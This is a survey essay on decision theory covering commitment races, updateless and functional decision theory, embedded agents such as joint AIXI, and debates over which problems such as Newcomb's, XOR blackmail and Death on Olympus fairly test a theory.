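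Take two agents in a dispute, each of whom can insist on its demands or give way. With invented payoffs, each agent receives:

| | The other gives way | The other insists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give way | 5 | 2 |
| Insist | 10 | −100 |

An agent that waits to see what the other does will give way to anyone already committed to insisting, since 2 is better than −100. Knowing this, the other agent can commit and get 10. So each would like to commit first. If an agent thinks the other will give way with probability p, insisting is worth 10p − 100(1 − p) and giving way is worth 5p + 2(1 − p). Insisting is better if p is above about 95%. Two agents that are each 96% sure the other will give way will both insist and get −100.

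More thought might have corrected their mistaken confidence, but thinking is risky here because an agent can learn what the other will do by reasoning about it as well as by watching it. If an agent works out that the other will insist, it will want to give way, and the other may have predicted that. So each agent has a reason to commit before thinking much about the other.

An updateless agent is still in the race to decide first, because it tries to choose the policy that looks best by its starting beliefs before anyone else can influence it. When two updateless agents meet, each wants to go first but also wants to know how the other will respond.

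*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that an agent avoid simulating the other side until it has made a commitment. In April 2025, its author added that he had found a potentially fatal flaw in this solution. He now hopes only that it would stop a small conflict between two commitments from growing into a disaster.

Commitments can also help. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of two AI systems that each commit to cooperating if and only if the other has made the same commitment, much as FairBot does. But the ability to make commitments could also let each system lock in demands that the other will never accept.

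### Is there a right amount of updatelessness?

Dai now doubts that UDT is on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he wrote that commitment races extend to reasoning about mathematics, and that nobody has made the most obvious form of logical updatelessness work. He also pointed out that UDT agents are supposed to find correlations with other agents by studying their own source code, which humans can't do. He thinks this research has mostly replaced one open problem, the choice between CDT and EDT, with many others.

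Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, argued in 2024 that agents face a trade-off that clever design cannot remove. Learning a digit of pi may help an agent in many ways, but it also stops the agent from coordinating with the version of itself that would have existed had the digit been different. Decision theories range from updating on every fact to updating on none, and Soto saw no simple rule for choosing among those in between.

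Yudkowsky replied that a properly updateless agent has no reason to avoid information. It learns whatever it likes and then responds as its past self would have wanted, so learning can't hurt it, except perhaps when somebody punishes it just for knowing something.

Yudkowsky's description fits an agent that can tell what its past self would have wanted. Such an agent can look at the coin safely, because the best policy is easy to calculate from the original odds. In a commitment race, though, an agent with limited time has to think to find its best policy, and this thinking may reveal what the other agent will do. Soto considered the suggestion that an agent might learn everything and then decide which facts to use. He answered that if this decision depends on the facts, others can exploit it, and if it doesn't, the agent is just updateless.

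In a 2024 post, Demski defends a compromise called open-minded updatelessness. He begins with an Omega that returns every week to ask for another $100, citing the same coin toss each time. A strictly updateless agent keeps paying because its prior probability of heads is still 50%. Several readers were happy with this, and one noted that it amounts to a single mugging with higher stakes.

Demski's other examples are more troubling for UDT. A broad prior includes strange worlds, such as one where lizards reward agents for refusing counterfactual muggings on Earth. An ordinary Bayesian agent may start with strange beliefs too, but evidence can reduce their weight. A UDT agent never reduces the weight of a world, so the lizards can influence its behaviour forever, as No-mega could. Demski thought it unlikely that worlds rewarding opposite behaviour would all cancel out, though he conceded that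 he had overstated how often the agent would go wrong.

The trouble extends to agents that are meant to learn what to value. Suppose an agent gives equal odds to two hypotheses about its values, and will later observe which is correct. Under the first, filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 and making puppies is worth nothing. Under the second, filling the world with puppies is worth 90 and making rainbows is worth nothing. In an ordinary version, each hypothesis counts only what the agent makes in the world where that hypothesis is true. In what Demski calls the "nosy neighbour" version, it also counts what the agent would make in the other world.

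| Policy | Expected value, ordinary version | Expected value, nosy version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whatever proves to be valuable | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

In the ordinary version, the agent does best to learn its values and act on them. In the nosy version, it does best to make rainbows even after learning that it should value puppies. Although the difference is only 5 points, the agent will never change its mind.

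An open-minded agent may revise its prior when it thinks of a possibility it had missed, or when it reflects on what a reasonable prior would be. It is otherwise updateless, so it can still pay in counterfactual mugging. This seems closer to how a thoughtful person would behave, but somebody has to decide which discoveries justify revising the prior and which are evidence to ignore. A critic of Demski's post thought this was a question for philosophy, and that sufficiently good priors would give the lizards little weight anyway.

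Another compromise is for the agent to choose its future policy using everything it knows now, without honouring commitments it would have made when it knew less. Such an agent would pay in muggings it had foreseen, but not in Nesov's, where it first hears of the game after the coin toss. If it could rewrite itself from the moment it was switched on, it might still commit itself to a policy before it had learned anything useful.

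### Recent formal models of embedded agents

Several papers from 2025 address parts of these problems, and two of them start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. It is not part of its environment and does not consider what kind of program it is.

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study the most direct way to put AIXI inside its world. Their "joint AIXI" treats its actions and what it perceives as one sequence and predicts both by the same rules. Its actions then count as evidence about which world it is in, so its reasoning is broadly evidential.

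Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail, and Wyeth and Hutter prove that it can. In their example, the environment copies the agent's last action, 0 or 1, and returns it as a reward. Even with a pattern this simple, for some sequences of actions the agent never becomes reliably confident that the next reward will match its action. This can happen because joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any of the worlds it considers, so its hypotheses may not include one that describes its own behaviour.

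The actions in this proof come from an imaginary adversary, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose them. They also show that rescaling the agent's predictions to add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment of this kind. They prefer an older remedy, a "reflective oracle", which is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The oracle lets an agent include agents like itself among its hypotheses. This addresses self-prediction but not which evidence to ignore, and Wyeth and Hutter explicitly leave UDT aside.

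Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, go further towards a decision theory. Their agent has beliefs about whole universes, each containing the agent, its surroundings and any other agents, so it is uncertain about its own policy as well as the world. When it considers an action, it gives more weight to universes in which it takes that action. If some of those universes contain agents similar to it, it also changes its forecast of what they will do, and so it can cooperate with a copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

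Meulemans and colleagues offer this as a replacement for logical counterfactuals. The agent doesn't know which program it is, so it never has to suppose that a known program returns something it doesn't return. To avoid EDT's 0/0, they require a "grain of uncertainty", which means the agent gives every possible history some positive probability. The agent can meet this requirement by including one universe where everything happens at random among those it considers possible.

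This makes the conditional probabilities well defined but not necessarily sensible. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any deterministic policy and environment, some set of beliefs makes that policy look best to the agent. An agent may believe that departing from its usual behaviour is a sign that it lives in a terrible universe. It then never departs, so it never finds out that the belief is wrong. Garrabrant's rich trader trapped its agent in much the same way. Random exploration could free the agent, but Meulemans and colleagues warn that it could also lead the agent to disable itself.

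The model deals well with agents that predict each other, because its central predictor can consistently forecast worlds containing agents that rely on it. This avoids an endless regress of "I predict that you predict". But the model's ideal agents can't be computed, so it doesn't explain how an agent with limited time should reason about a digit of pi. These agents also update on everything they observe, and would presumably refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging once they saw how the coin landed.

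In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study reflective consistency. They ask when an agent that can change itself would keep its properties over time, which researchers call "tiling". Löb's theorem was an obstacle for earlier work on agents that must prove their actions are good. Demski and colleagues sketch positive results for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of UDT.

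A commenter on Demski's 2024 post had already questioned an important assumption behind such results. An agent's choice of policy for its successor may correlate with different things than the successor's own choices do. In the commenter's example, a person programs an AI system to take some action, and a thousand years later a vastly more intelligent descendant of that system decides whether to take it. The person's choice probably correlates mainly with the choices of other humans, and the descendant's with those of other superintelligences, so the person might not want the descendant to decide by its own correlations. Demski agreed that ruling this out requires a big assumption, roughly that the world responds only to an agent's policy and not to how the agent arrives at it.

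## Functional decision theory: a return to the graph

Proof search and logical induction were attempts to work out, from a description of the world, what depends on an agent's choice. Functional decision theory (FDT) starts from a finished graph, as TDT did. MIRI announced FDT in March 2017, in *New paper*, as a proposal for a general-purpose decision theory, along with the first version of Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Yudkowsky and Soares gave a fuller account later that year.

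### From TDT to FDT

Both theories choose the action with the highest expected utility, and both calculate it by surgery on a node that stands for the output of the agent's own reasoning:

TDT: EU(a) = Σ u(o) · P(this computation yields a □→ o | rest of universe)

FDT: EU(a) = Σ u(o) · P(o | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

In the second formula, P is the agent's probabilities, G is a graph of what depends on what, and x is what the agent has observed. FDT(P, G, x) is the node for the output of the FDT procedure on those inputs. The agent supposes that this output is a certain action and recomputes whatever is downstream of that node in the graph.

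Yudkowsky's phrase "this computation" has become a function with its inputs written out, though the formula still refers to itself.

The bigger change is in how the agent uses evidence. A TDT agent conditions on the "rest of universe" and needs a separate rule for recomputing facts downstream of its decision. An FDT agent uses its observation only to determine which node to set, and doesn't condition on it. It sets FDT(P, G, full) if it sees a full box and FDT(P, G, empty) if it sees an empty one, and P stays the same in both cases.

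FDT also omits the "significant extra steps", related to ratifiability, that Yudkowsky wanted to add to TDT in 2010. He and Soares consider it an advantage that their theory needs no ratification procedure.

Yudkowsky and Soares extend the theory to agents that can't read their own preferences, which Yudkowsky had excluded from TDT. In their version of the smoking lesion, the lesion gives people a taste for smoking worth $1,000, and the agent doesn't know whether she has it. Her graph contains one function node for an agent with the taste and another for an agent without it. The lesion determines which node controls her act but doesn't affect what either function outputs. If she has the lesion with probability p, setting the first node to "smoke" adds $1,000 × p to her expected payoff and doesn't change her risk of cancer, so she smokes. They still think the problem is badly confused and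 recommend that philosophers drop it.

### Two transparent boxes

FDT disagrees with both older theories on the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. The predictor is 99% accurate, and fills the large box if and only if it expects the agent to take only that box after seeing that it is full. CDT and EDT agents who see the million both condition on this, compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000, and take both boxes. The predictor can foresee that, so these agents will nearly always find the large box empty.

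An FDT agent sets the node for what she does on seeing a full box, and the prediction and the contents of the box are downstream of it. Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes on finding the large one empty:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

The first value is larger for every q, so she takes one box. An agent facing an empty box should take the $1,000, so q should be 1, which makes the two values $990,010 and $11,000.

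Most of the second calculation concerns an agent looking at an empty box, which is odd because the actual agent is looking at a full one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and point out that the problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, where many people think the agent should pay. Critics including Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, and MacAskill think FDT's advice in cases like this is wrong.

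TDT would also recommend taking one box here, because it recomputes downstream facts. The two theories disagree in counterfactual mugging, where a TDT agent refuses to pay. An FDT agent keeps the probability of heads at 50% even after seeing the coin land, so it pays. FDT therefore gives the same answer as UDT and, like UDT, depends on the agent's initial probabilities.

The formula chooses one action for one observation, as Dai's first algorithm did, so it should have the same trouble with his two numbered copies. The outputs for "you are number 1" and "you are number 2" are separate nodes, and the formula doesn't coordinate them. In footnotes, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, though as far as they can tell, the two versions give different results only in problems with several agents. Their preferred version is close to UDT1.1,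 with a graph in place of the "mathematical intuition".

### Death on Olympus

Levinstein and Soares base their argument on an old story in which Death tells a man in Damascus, "I am coming for you tomorrow." Death has already chosen which city to visit by perfectly predicting where the man will be. The man can stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and he values his survival at $1,000.

A CDT agent who expects to stay thinks Death will be in Damascus and wants to flee, but once he expects to flee, he wants to stay. In the philosopher James Joyce's version of CDT, the agent's expectations settle at a 50.05% chance of staying, where the two options look equally good. He may then pay the dollar to die in Aleppo. An FDT agent sees that Death will be wherever he goes, so he stays in Damascus.

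Levinstein and Soares's main counterexample to CDT, Death on Olympus, makes travel to Aleppo free and adds a third option, climbing Mount Olympus. The climb costs $1,001, but anyone who dies on the mountain gets a conversation with the gods worth $1,501.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
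| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Climbing is worse than either alternative in every column, so any standard version of CDT rules it out, and the agent dies in one of the cities with nothing. For an FDT agent, Death's location varies with the output of her function, so she compares only the outcomes on the diagonal ($0, $0 and $500) and climbs.

Levinstein and Soares expect more agreement about this case than about Newcomb's problem. A causal theorist who accepts the dominance argument for taking both boxes can also accept it here, but it is harder to feel comfortable with an agent who is certain to die and turns down $500.

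EDT agents also climb. Levinstein and Soares separate FDT from EDT with XOR blackmail, a problem from Soares and Fallenstein. A homeowner has heard that her house may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether it does, and writes to ask her for $1,000. He explains in the letter that he sent it if and only if either the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't.

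An EDT agent who receives the letter reasons that paying would mean she has no termites, so she pays. But people who pay have termites just as often as people who don't, and paying only changes who receives a letter. CDT and FDT agents refuse because neither graph has an arrow from the agent's choice to the termites. The letter links her choice to the termites much as the full box linked the choice of Drescher's agent to a digit of pi. An FDT agent avoids the mistake by not conditioning on the letter.

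### Who draws the graph?

Yudkowsky and Soares first state their theory using an operator called "true", which would turn the agent's probabilities into a description of how things would be if some mathematical statement were true, even when it is false. They concede that nobody knows how to define this operator. They get around this by requiring the graph G as an input, so that ordinary graph surgery can replace the operator.

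Pearl worked out how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for arrows that start from mathematical facts. Yudkowsky and Soares aren't sure this can be done within Pearl's framework, and call it "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. They consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians already reason this way about unproved conjectures. An FDT agent also needs only a narrow range of such judgements, mostly about how other people's predictions would change if its own output were different. Levinstein and Soares add that the theory needs an account of similarity between algorithms, to cover a predictor who runs a decent but imperfect model of the agent.

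One of Levinstein and Soares's examples shows how much depends on who draws the graph. In Murder Lesion, an agent decides whether to shoot a tyrant. A fifth of the population has a brain lesion that makes people more willing to shoot but also makes their hands shake, so they miss. Shooting is worth −30 with the lesion and 10 without it, and not shooting is worth 0.

A CDT agent can draw an arrow from the lesion to the act. An FDT agent can't draw the same arrow to the FDT node, because a function's output depends only on its inputs and a lesion can't change it. Levinstein and Soares therefore suppose that some people shoot or hold back automatically, with the lesion affecting which they do, and that FDT determines what everyone else does. They also suppose that FDT determines the act equally often with and without the lesion. Shooting is then worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2 when FDT determines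 the act, so the agent shoots.

They say the correct answer could change if the details were filled in differently. For example, if half of the people under FDT's control had the lesion, shooting would be worth −10 and the agent should not shoot. The original description of the problem doesn't specify which version is right.

FDT therefore does not address TDT's gap. It improves on the page of prose in the 2010 paper by specifying much more exactly what an agent should do once it has a graph. But whoever draws G must first decide which computations share a node and how strongly a near-copy's choice varies with the agent's. MacAskill's doubts about which algorithm a physical process implements apply to those decisions too.

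### Making the policy a physical object

In the Oxford thesis *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett tries to keep the influence over predictors that FDT gives an agent, but without FDT's logical nodes. Barnett objects that if an agent's function returns a, supposing it returns b is a contradiction, from which FDT could derive any payoff for b and so recommend anything.

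This objection is the problem of spurious proofs again. It relies on Barnett's definition of dependence, under which every logical consequence of the function's output depends on that output. Yudkowsky and Soares's agent instead follows only the arrows in the graph G. But the objection shows that ordinary logical consequence can't determine those arrows.

Barnett would have the agent ask what would happen if it used a different decision procedure, which is false but not impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar idea and rejected it. The predictor is forecasting the agent's actual function, so the agent must also imagine that the predictor responds as if that function behaved differently, and this brings back the original difficulty. Barnett's way round this is to treat the procedure as a physical thing that causes both the act and the prediction. In policy-based causal decision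 theory, the agent maximises

EU(a) = Σ u(o) · P(o | do(policy = "take a in this problem"))

The policy node stands for the earliest physical object that faithfully implements the agent's procedure, such as its original source code. That code has an ordinary causal effect on any predictor who has read it.

The agent's decision can depend on which object this is. In a problem from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher has a copy of an AI agent's original code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 unless the agent pays $100, but will release it only if confident that the agent would pay. The agent can modify itself so that it never pays. Soares and Fallenstein argued that even a causal agent that chose policies would decline to modify itself, because the researcher already has the copy. Barnett replies that the policy node is the original code, which is upstream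 of the copy, so the agent would modify itself and the researcher would not release the virus.

Barnett also describes two ways an agent might come to have a twin. In one, a professor writes an exact algorithm on a whiteboard and two students each build an agent that runs it. The writing on the whiteboard is the policy node for both agents, so they cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other, the professor only asks the students to use their favourite decision theory, and they happen to write the same algorithm. Each agent has its own policy node, with no arrow between the two, so they defect.

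An FDT agent would cooperate in both cases. The correlation in the second case is of the same kind as the one between the two calculators that led Yudkowsky to add a logical node. Barnett's approach avoids counterfactuals about mathematics, but as a result it does not handle the cases that most require them.

Applying functional decision theory also requires deciding where the policy ends and its causes begin. If a lesion that makes people smoke were counted as part of the policy, the agent would think it controlled the lesion and refrain from smoking. Barnett calls the choice of boundary "worryingly arbitrary".

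The level of detail in a policy also matters. Suppose a gym membership is worth $550 to someone and costs $600, or $500 if she registered her interest last year. She can't remember whether she did, so she should join only if she thinks it at least 50% likely that she registered. But the best plan covering both years is to register and then join, and an agent choosing between such plans would join no matter how unlikely it was that she had registered. Barnett avoids this by treating policies as different only when they disagree about the present act.

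Like an FDT agent, Barnett's agent ignores what it has learned since its policy was in place, so it pays in counterfactual mugging. Barnett admits to having no compelling argument for paying in that case, but defends ignoring the information because doing so also lets the agent make a believable promise in Parfit's hitchhiker.

### Does the agent know its own algorithm?

Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that FDT needs impossible suppositions only when an agent is certain which algorithm it runs. In the sentence "My algorithm returns 'one box'", "my algorithm" can refer to one particular function, whose output is a mathematical fact, or to whichever function I happen to run. On the second reading, the sentence could have been true even if it is actually false. People hardly ever know their own algorithm, so the second reading suits them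 better. Machines that can read their own code may not be able to avoid impossible suppositions this way.

Kocurek thinks the problem is solvable for those machines, though which solution is best remains open. Some philosophical theories of reasoning from impossible suppositions rank impossible worlds by how similar they are to ours, and others add nodes for necessary facts to causal models. Kocurek favours an approach in which the agent reinterprets the terms in the supposition so that it comes out true, then checks whether the conclusion is also true. This also answers Schwarz's worry that probabilities might stop obeying the usual axioms under an impossible supposition, because only the agent's terms change meaning, while the theorist's "not" and "and" keep their ordinary meanings.

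But the agent has to pick out the reasonable reinterpretations from a vast number of possible ones, which seems as hard as drawing the right arrows. Kocurek suggests that artificial agents might learn from experience which graphs lead to the most utility in typical problems. The reading that is easier for humans is also incomplete, because if I suppose that I run some other function, I still have to decide whether my twin runs it too. Barnett's two whiteboards show that people can disagree about that.

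### A node for the decision rule

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives every ordinary variable an extra parent that determines how that variable behaves. For a decision, this parent is the agent's decision rule, which assigns an action to each observation. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the decision rule to the predictor's forecasting method. A CDT agent intervenes on the decision, which cuts the decision off from the rule, while an FDT agent intervenes on the rule.

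The transparent version of Newcomb's problem also stays coherent when the prediction depends on the agent's rule. If the predictor forecast the act itself, an agent could falsify every forecast by taking both boxes when the large one was full and only the large one when it was empty.

MacDermott and colleagues then classify theories by two features. One is whether the agent conditions, performs surgery on a physical graph, or performs surgery on a graph that includes logical dependence. The other is whether it updates on what it sees. An updateless agent chooses a decision rule and also stops conditioning on its observations, and it needs to do both. This gives six theories:

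| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

FDT's success with the transparent boxes comes entirely from not updating, since updateless CDT does equally well without logical nodes. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the only one of the three problems where the logical graph helps FDT do better than updateless CDT. TDT doesn't fit neatly into any row, because it updates on some observations and not others.

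The graphs don't specify what it means to change a decision rule. It could mean changing what the source code turns into on one machine, which leaves the twin unaffected, or changing what it turns into everywhere, which changes the twin too. For the first, physical meaning, researchers could in principle run an experiment, assigning rules to similar agents at random and recording how the agents do. MacDermott and colleagues know of no experiment for the second, logical meaning. They conclude that FDT has an "epistemic problem", because nobody can say even in principle how an agent would find out what it needs to know.

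They suggest updateless EDT as a probable substitute. It needs only the correlations between decision rules and outcomes, and gives the same answers as FDT throughout the table. An agent using it also refuses to pay in XOR blackmail, because people whose rule is to pay are no less likely to have termites. MacDermott and colleagues expect it to differ from FDT only in problems like the smoking lesion, which many philosophers already regard as poorly defined. But conditioning on a rule requires giving it a nonzero probability, so an agent that was certain of its own rule would again get EDT's 0/0.

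## Is doing better on these problems the right test of a theory?

A causal decision theorist could accept a complete graph of everything that depends on an agent's computation and still take both of Newcomb's boxes, because causal and timeless decision theorists also disagree about what makes a decision theory correct. Yudkowsky wanted to judge theories by their results. He thought the goal in Newcomb's problem is to leave with the most money, and that a theory whose followers predictably leave with less should be replaced, however reasonable its arguments sound.

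### Which problems are fair tests?

Bad results don't always count against a theory. In a case Yudkowsky calls the Alphabetical Box, a superintelligence will kill an agent's daughter unless the agent chooses between two boxes by alphabetical order, without considering the consequences. It monitors the agent's thoughts, so picking the right box for some other reason won't save her. People who choose alphabetically do better than people who weigh consequences, but nobody concludes that we should choose alphabetically. Similarly, in the chewing gum problem, gum chewers die younger than abstainers because of a gene, so their earlier deaths are no argument against chewing gum.

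Yudkowsky therefore distinguished two classes of problem. In an action-determined problem, the outcome depends on the agent only through the acts it actually performs. In a decision-determined problem, the outcome may also depend on what sort of decision the agent makes, so somebody can forecast the decision and act on the forecast beforehand. Nothing else about the agent, such as its genes or its algorithm, may affect the outcome. The usual version of Newcomb's problem is decision-determined, but Nozick's original isn't, because he specifies in a footnote that the predictor leaves box B empty if it expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin.

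Yudkowsky then describes an agent called Gloria, who works out what people receive for each possible decision and makes the one with the best result. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxers receive $900,000 on average and two-boxers receive $101,000, so she takes one box. By construction, no agent can systematically do better than Gloria on decision-determined problems. Likewise, no agent can systematically do better than CDT on action-determined problems, but these are a special case of decision-determined problems, so Gloria does equally well on them. Yudkowsky wanted TDT to make Gloria's choices whenever it has the same information.

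A causal theorist may reply that nobody meets a perfect predictor. Yudkowsky answers with Parfit's hitchhiker, where the driver wants her money, has no interest in punishing rational people, and can read faces to some extent, as most of us can. A CDT agent might pay her to protect its reputation, but a reputation reflects only past acts that others can look up. If a faint blush also affects how the driver treats the agent, CDT's calculations are slightly wrong, though often not by enough to change the decision.

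Yudkowsky's definition of the class lets the outcome depend only on decisions that the agent definitely faces at some point. This excludes counterfactual mugging, where Omega's payment on heads depends on an answer that the agent gives only on tails. Read strictly, the definition also excludes Parfit's hitchhiker, because an agent left in the desert never reaches the cash machine.

### Would other agents choose to become TDT agents?

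Yudkowsky's other argument appeals to reflective consistency, the requirement that an agent not want to rewrite its own way of making decisions. CDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem. He thought EDT failed it too, and invented a problem called Newcomb's Soda to show this.

Researchers give each person one of two sodas at random. One creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the other for vanilla. Everyone who drank the soda that creates the desire for chocolate will receive $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream will receive $1,000. Of the past participants who chose each flavour, 90% had drunk the matching soda.

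| When the EDT agent decides | Chocolate ice cream | Vanilla ice cream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After drinking the soda | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| Before drinking the soda | $500,000 | $501,000 |

After drinking, the agent treats its choice as evidence about the soda and picks chocolate. Before drinking, its decision isn't evidence about which soda it will get, so it would commit to eating vanilla. Its payoff for eating a given flavour doesn't depend on when it decided, so Yudkowsky considers this inconsistent. He put both problems to four friends who hadn't heard of Newcomb's problem. Three took one box and ate vanilla, a combination that neither CDT nor EDT recommends. He admits this is a very small sample.

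An agent could avoid rewriting itself by valuing its way of thinking for its own sake. Isaac Asimov reportedly said he would take only box A, the one with the thousand dollars. Yudkowsky considers an agent with that value only trivially consistent, because no reward could persuade it to change.

A more serious limitation is that a CDT agent able to rewrite itself would abandon CDT but wouldn't adopt TDT, because it chooses its new program for its physical effects. Suppose the predictor scans the agent on Monday and the agent can rewrite itself on Tuesday. Rewriting can't affect the scan, so the new program will still take both boxes in that game. It will take one box only against predictors who examine the agent after the rewrite. A TDT agent would take one box against both. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* calls what CDT turns into "a crippled and inelegant form of TDT".

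TDT agents would also rewrite themselves if they expected counterfactual muggings. The Alphabetical Box shows that an agent can want to replace its theory even when the theory isn't wrong. So the argument from reflective consistency needs a class of fair problems as much as the argument from winnings does.

### Dai's submission game

Both arguments count against TDT in Wei Dai's 2009 game, in which a CDT player exploits TDT players. Omega has two TDT programs that can't modify themselves. Somebody submits a third program, whose source code Omega shows to the other two. The programs then play a Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing which opponent they face.

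| Program submitted | Its move | TDT opponent's move | Its payoff | Opponent's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDT | Defect | Cooperate | 6 | 0 |
| TDT | Cooperate | Cooperate | 5 | 5 |

Even a follower of TDT should therefore submit CDT. If she had to play the game herself for large enough stakes, and could first change how she makes decisions, she would stop following TDT. Dai concluded that TDT isn't reflectively consistent.

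Yudkowsky replied that the game probably isn't decision-determined. A TDT program can't defect without the other two defecting as well, but a CDT program can, so different algorithms face different payoffs for the same move.

He also wondered whether Omega's programs should be so easy to exploit. If they defected whenever somebody submitted CDT, the CDT program would get 1 while a TDT program would still get 5, and nobody would have a reason to submit CDT. But defecting against a CDT program already submitted would lower their own expected payoff from 2.5 to 1. The policy works only if the person submitting the program foresees it and submits TDT instead. Yudkowsky also asked how the two TDT programs came to be in the game if the sensible choice is always CDT. If everyone reasoned as Dai suggests, every program would be CDT and each would get 1.

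The reply about the class is correct. But people wanted a new decision theory partly for programs that read one another's code, so a guarantee that excludes this game is less useful than it sounds.

### A problem with a TDT agent inside it

*Problematic Problems for TDT*, a LessWrong post from 2012, describes a case that seems to meet Yudkowsky's conditions. Box A holds $1,000. Omega, who is always truthful, announces that it has simulated a TDT agent facing this problem. Omega put $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent took only box B, and nothing if it took both boxes.

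A real TDT agent sees that its decision and the simulated one must match, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent works out that the simulated agent took one box, takes both, and gets $1,001,000. An EDT agent can do the same. The post also describes a game with ten boxes in which TDT agents have a 10% chance of winning, while other agents can win every time.

The post argues that this is fair, since the reward depends only on which boxes the player takes and Omega doesn't check which theory the player follows. One commenter objected that TDT agents don't face the same problem as everyone else, because other agents know that they aren't the simulation. Another pointed out that a trivially altered TDT program could notice that its code differs from the simulated code and safely take both boxes. But programs that treated such small differences as important would also fail to cooperate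 with one another in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

In another version, Omega tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent, so the problem no longer singles out TDT. A real TDT agent averages $500,000, while a real CDT agent averages $501,000 (the commenter who described this version gave $500,500, apparently by mistake). The TDT agent would not gain by copying the CDT agent, because box B would then always be empty. One defender concluded that CDT makes a mistake here that mostly hurts TDT agents.

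Fairness was supposed to mean that everyone who makes the same decision gets the same payoff. Causal theorists will say this holds here, because box B is already full and taking both boxes would give anyone $1,001,000. A TDT agent will say it doesn't, because box B would be empty if that agent took both boxes. Whether the problem is fair therefore depends on what would happen if the agent chose differently, which is what the theories disagree about.

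### Rewarding irrationality

When asked why they aren't rich, causal theorists have long given the answer that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave in 1978: if a good predictor rewards predicted irrationality, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded". Yudkowsky replies that Newcomb's predictor ignores how people reason and rewards anyone who will take one box, including someone who picks that option because it comes first in the alphabet.

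James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, gives a more careful answer through two characters. Irene leaves the thousand dollars behind and is rich, while Rachel takes it and is not. Rachel admits that she wishes she were like Irene, because she would like the choice Irene had, between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. She still thinks Irene should have taken the extra thousand. Yudkowsky objects that Rachel envies Irene only for being someone who takes one box, not for her genes or her algorithm, and that Rachel is now deciding whether to be such a person. Rachel can answer that this was settled before she started deciding. Both replies rely on reasons that the other side already rejects.

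Gibbard and Harper also used the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. They thought it absurd to leave behind a visible thousand dollars, and argued that "why aren't you rich?" must be a bad question if it leads to that choice. Yudkowsky replied with a character called Abby, whose brain has a fault. Whenever she has exactly four options, she takes the first in alphabetical order, so she prefers an eight per cent chance of $100 to a ninety per cent chance of $10,000. Her choice feels right to her, and the alternative seems absurd. She can discover the fault only by comparing what happens to people who choose in different ways. Yudkowsky argued that we will never change our minds if we test new theories by whether their advice feels right under the old one.

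### Blackmail and useful dispositions

Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT for a philosophy journal, accepts that it can be useful to be disposed to act irrationally, but denies that this makes the act rational. In his example, a man can hide a ruinous secret by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not perfect, and the man knows he will never be in this situation again. Under FDT, he should refuse, since people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane, because the man is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

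Suppose that ruin costs $1,000,000 and the blackmailer wrongly targets a refuser once in ten million cases. Among everyone with a secret, refusers lose an average of ten cents and payers lose about $1. Among people who have received a demand, refusers lose $1,000,000 and payers lose $1. FDT, which refuses, looks better in the first comparison, and CDT, which pays, looks better in the second.

A defender replied under Schwarz's post that the cases where CDT does better are improbable, or impossible if the blackmailer predicts perfectly. Schwarz answered that a theory should give good results across many decision problems "no matter how these problems came about", but conceded that he couldn't prove this was the right test. Another defender suggested that the blackmailed man might be a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's forecast. Schwarz said he was sure that he was real. Someone inside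 a detailed simulation would be equally sure, but most forecasts don't involve simulations that detailed.

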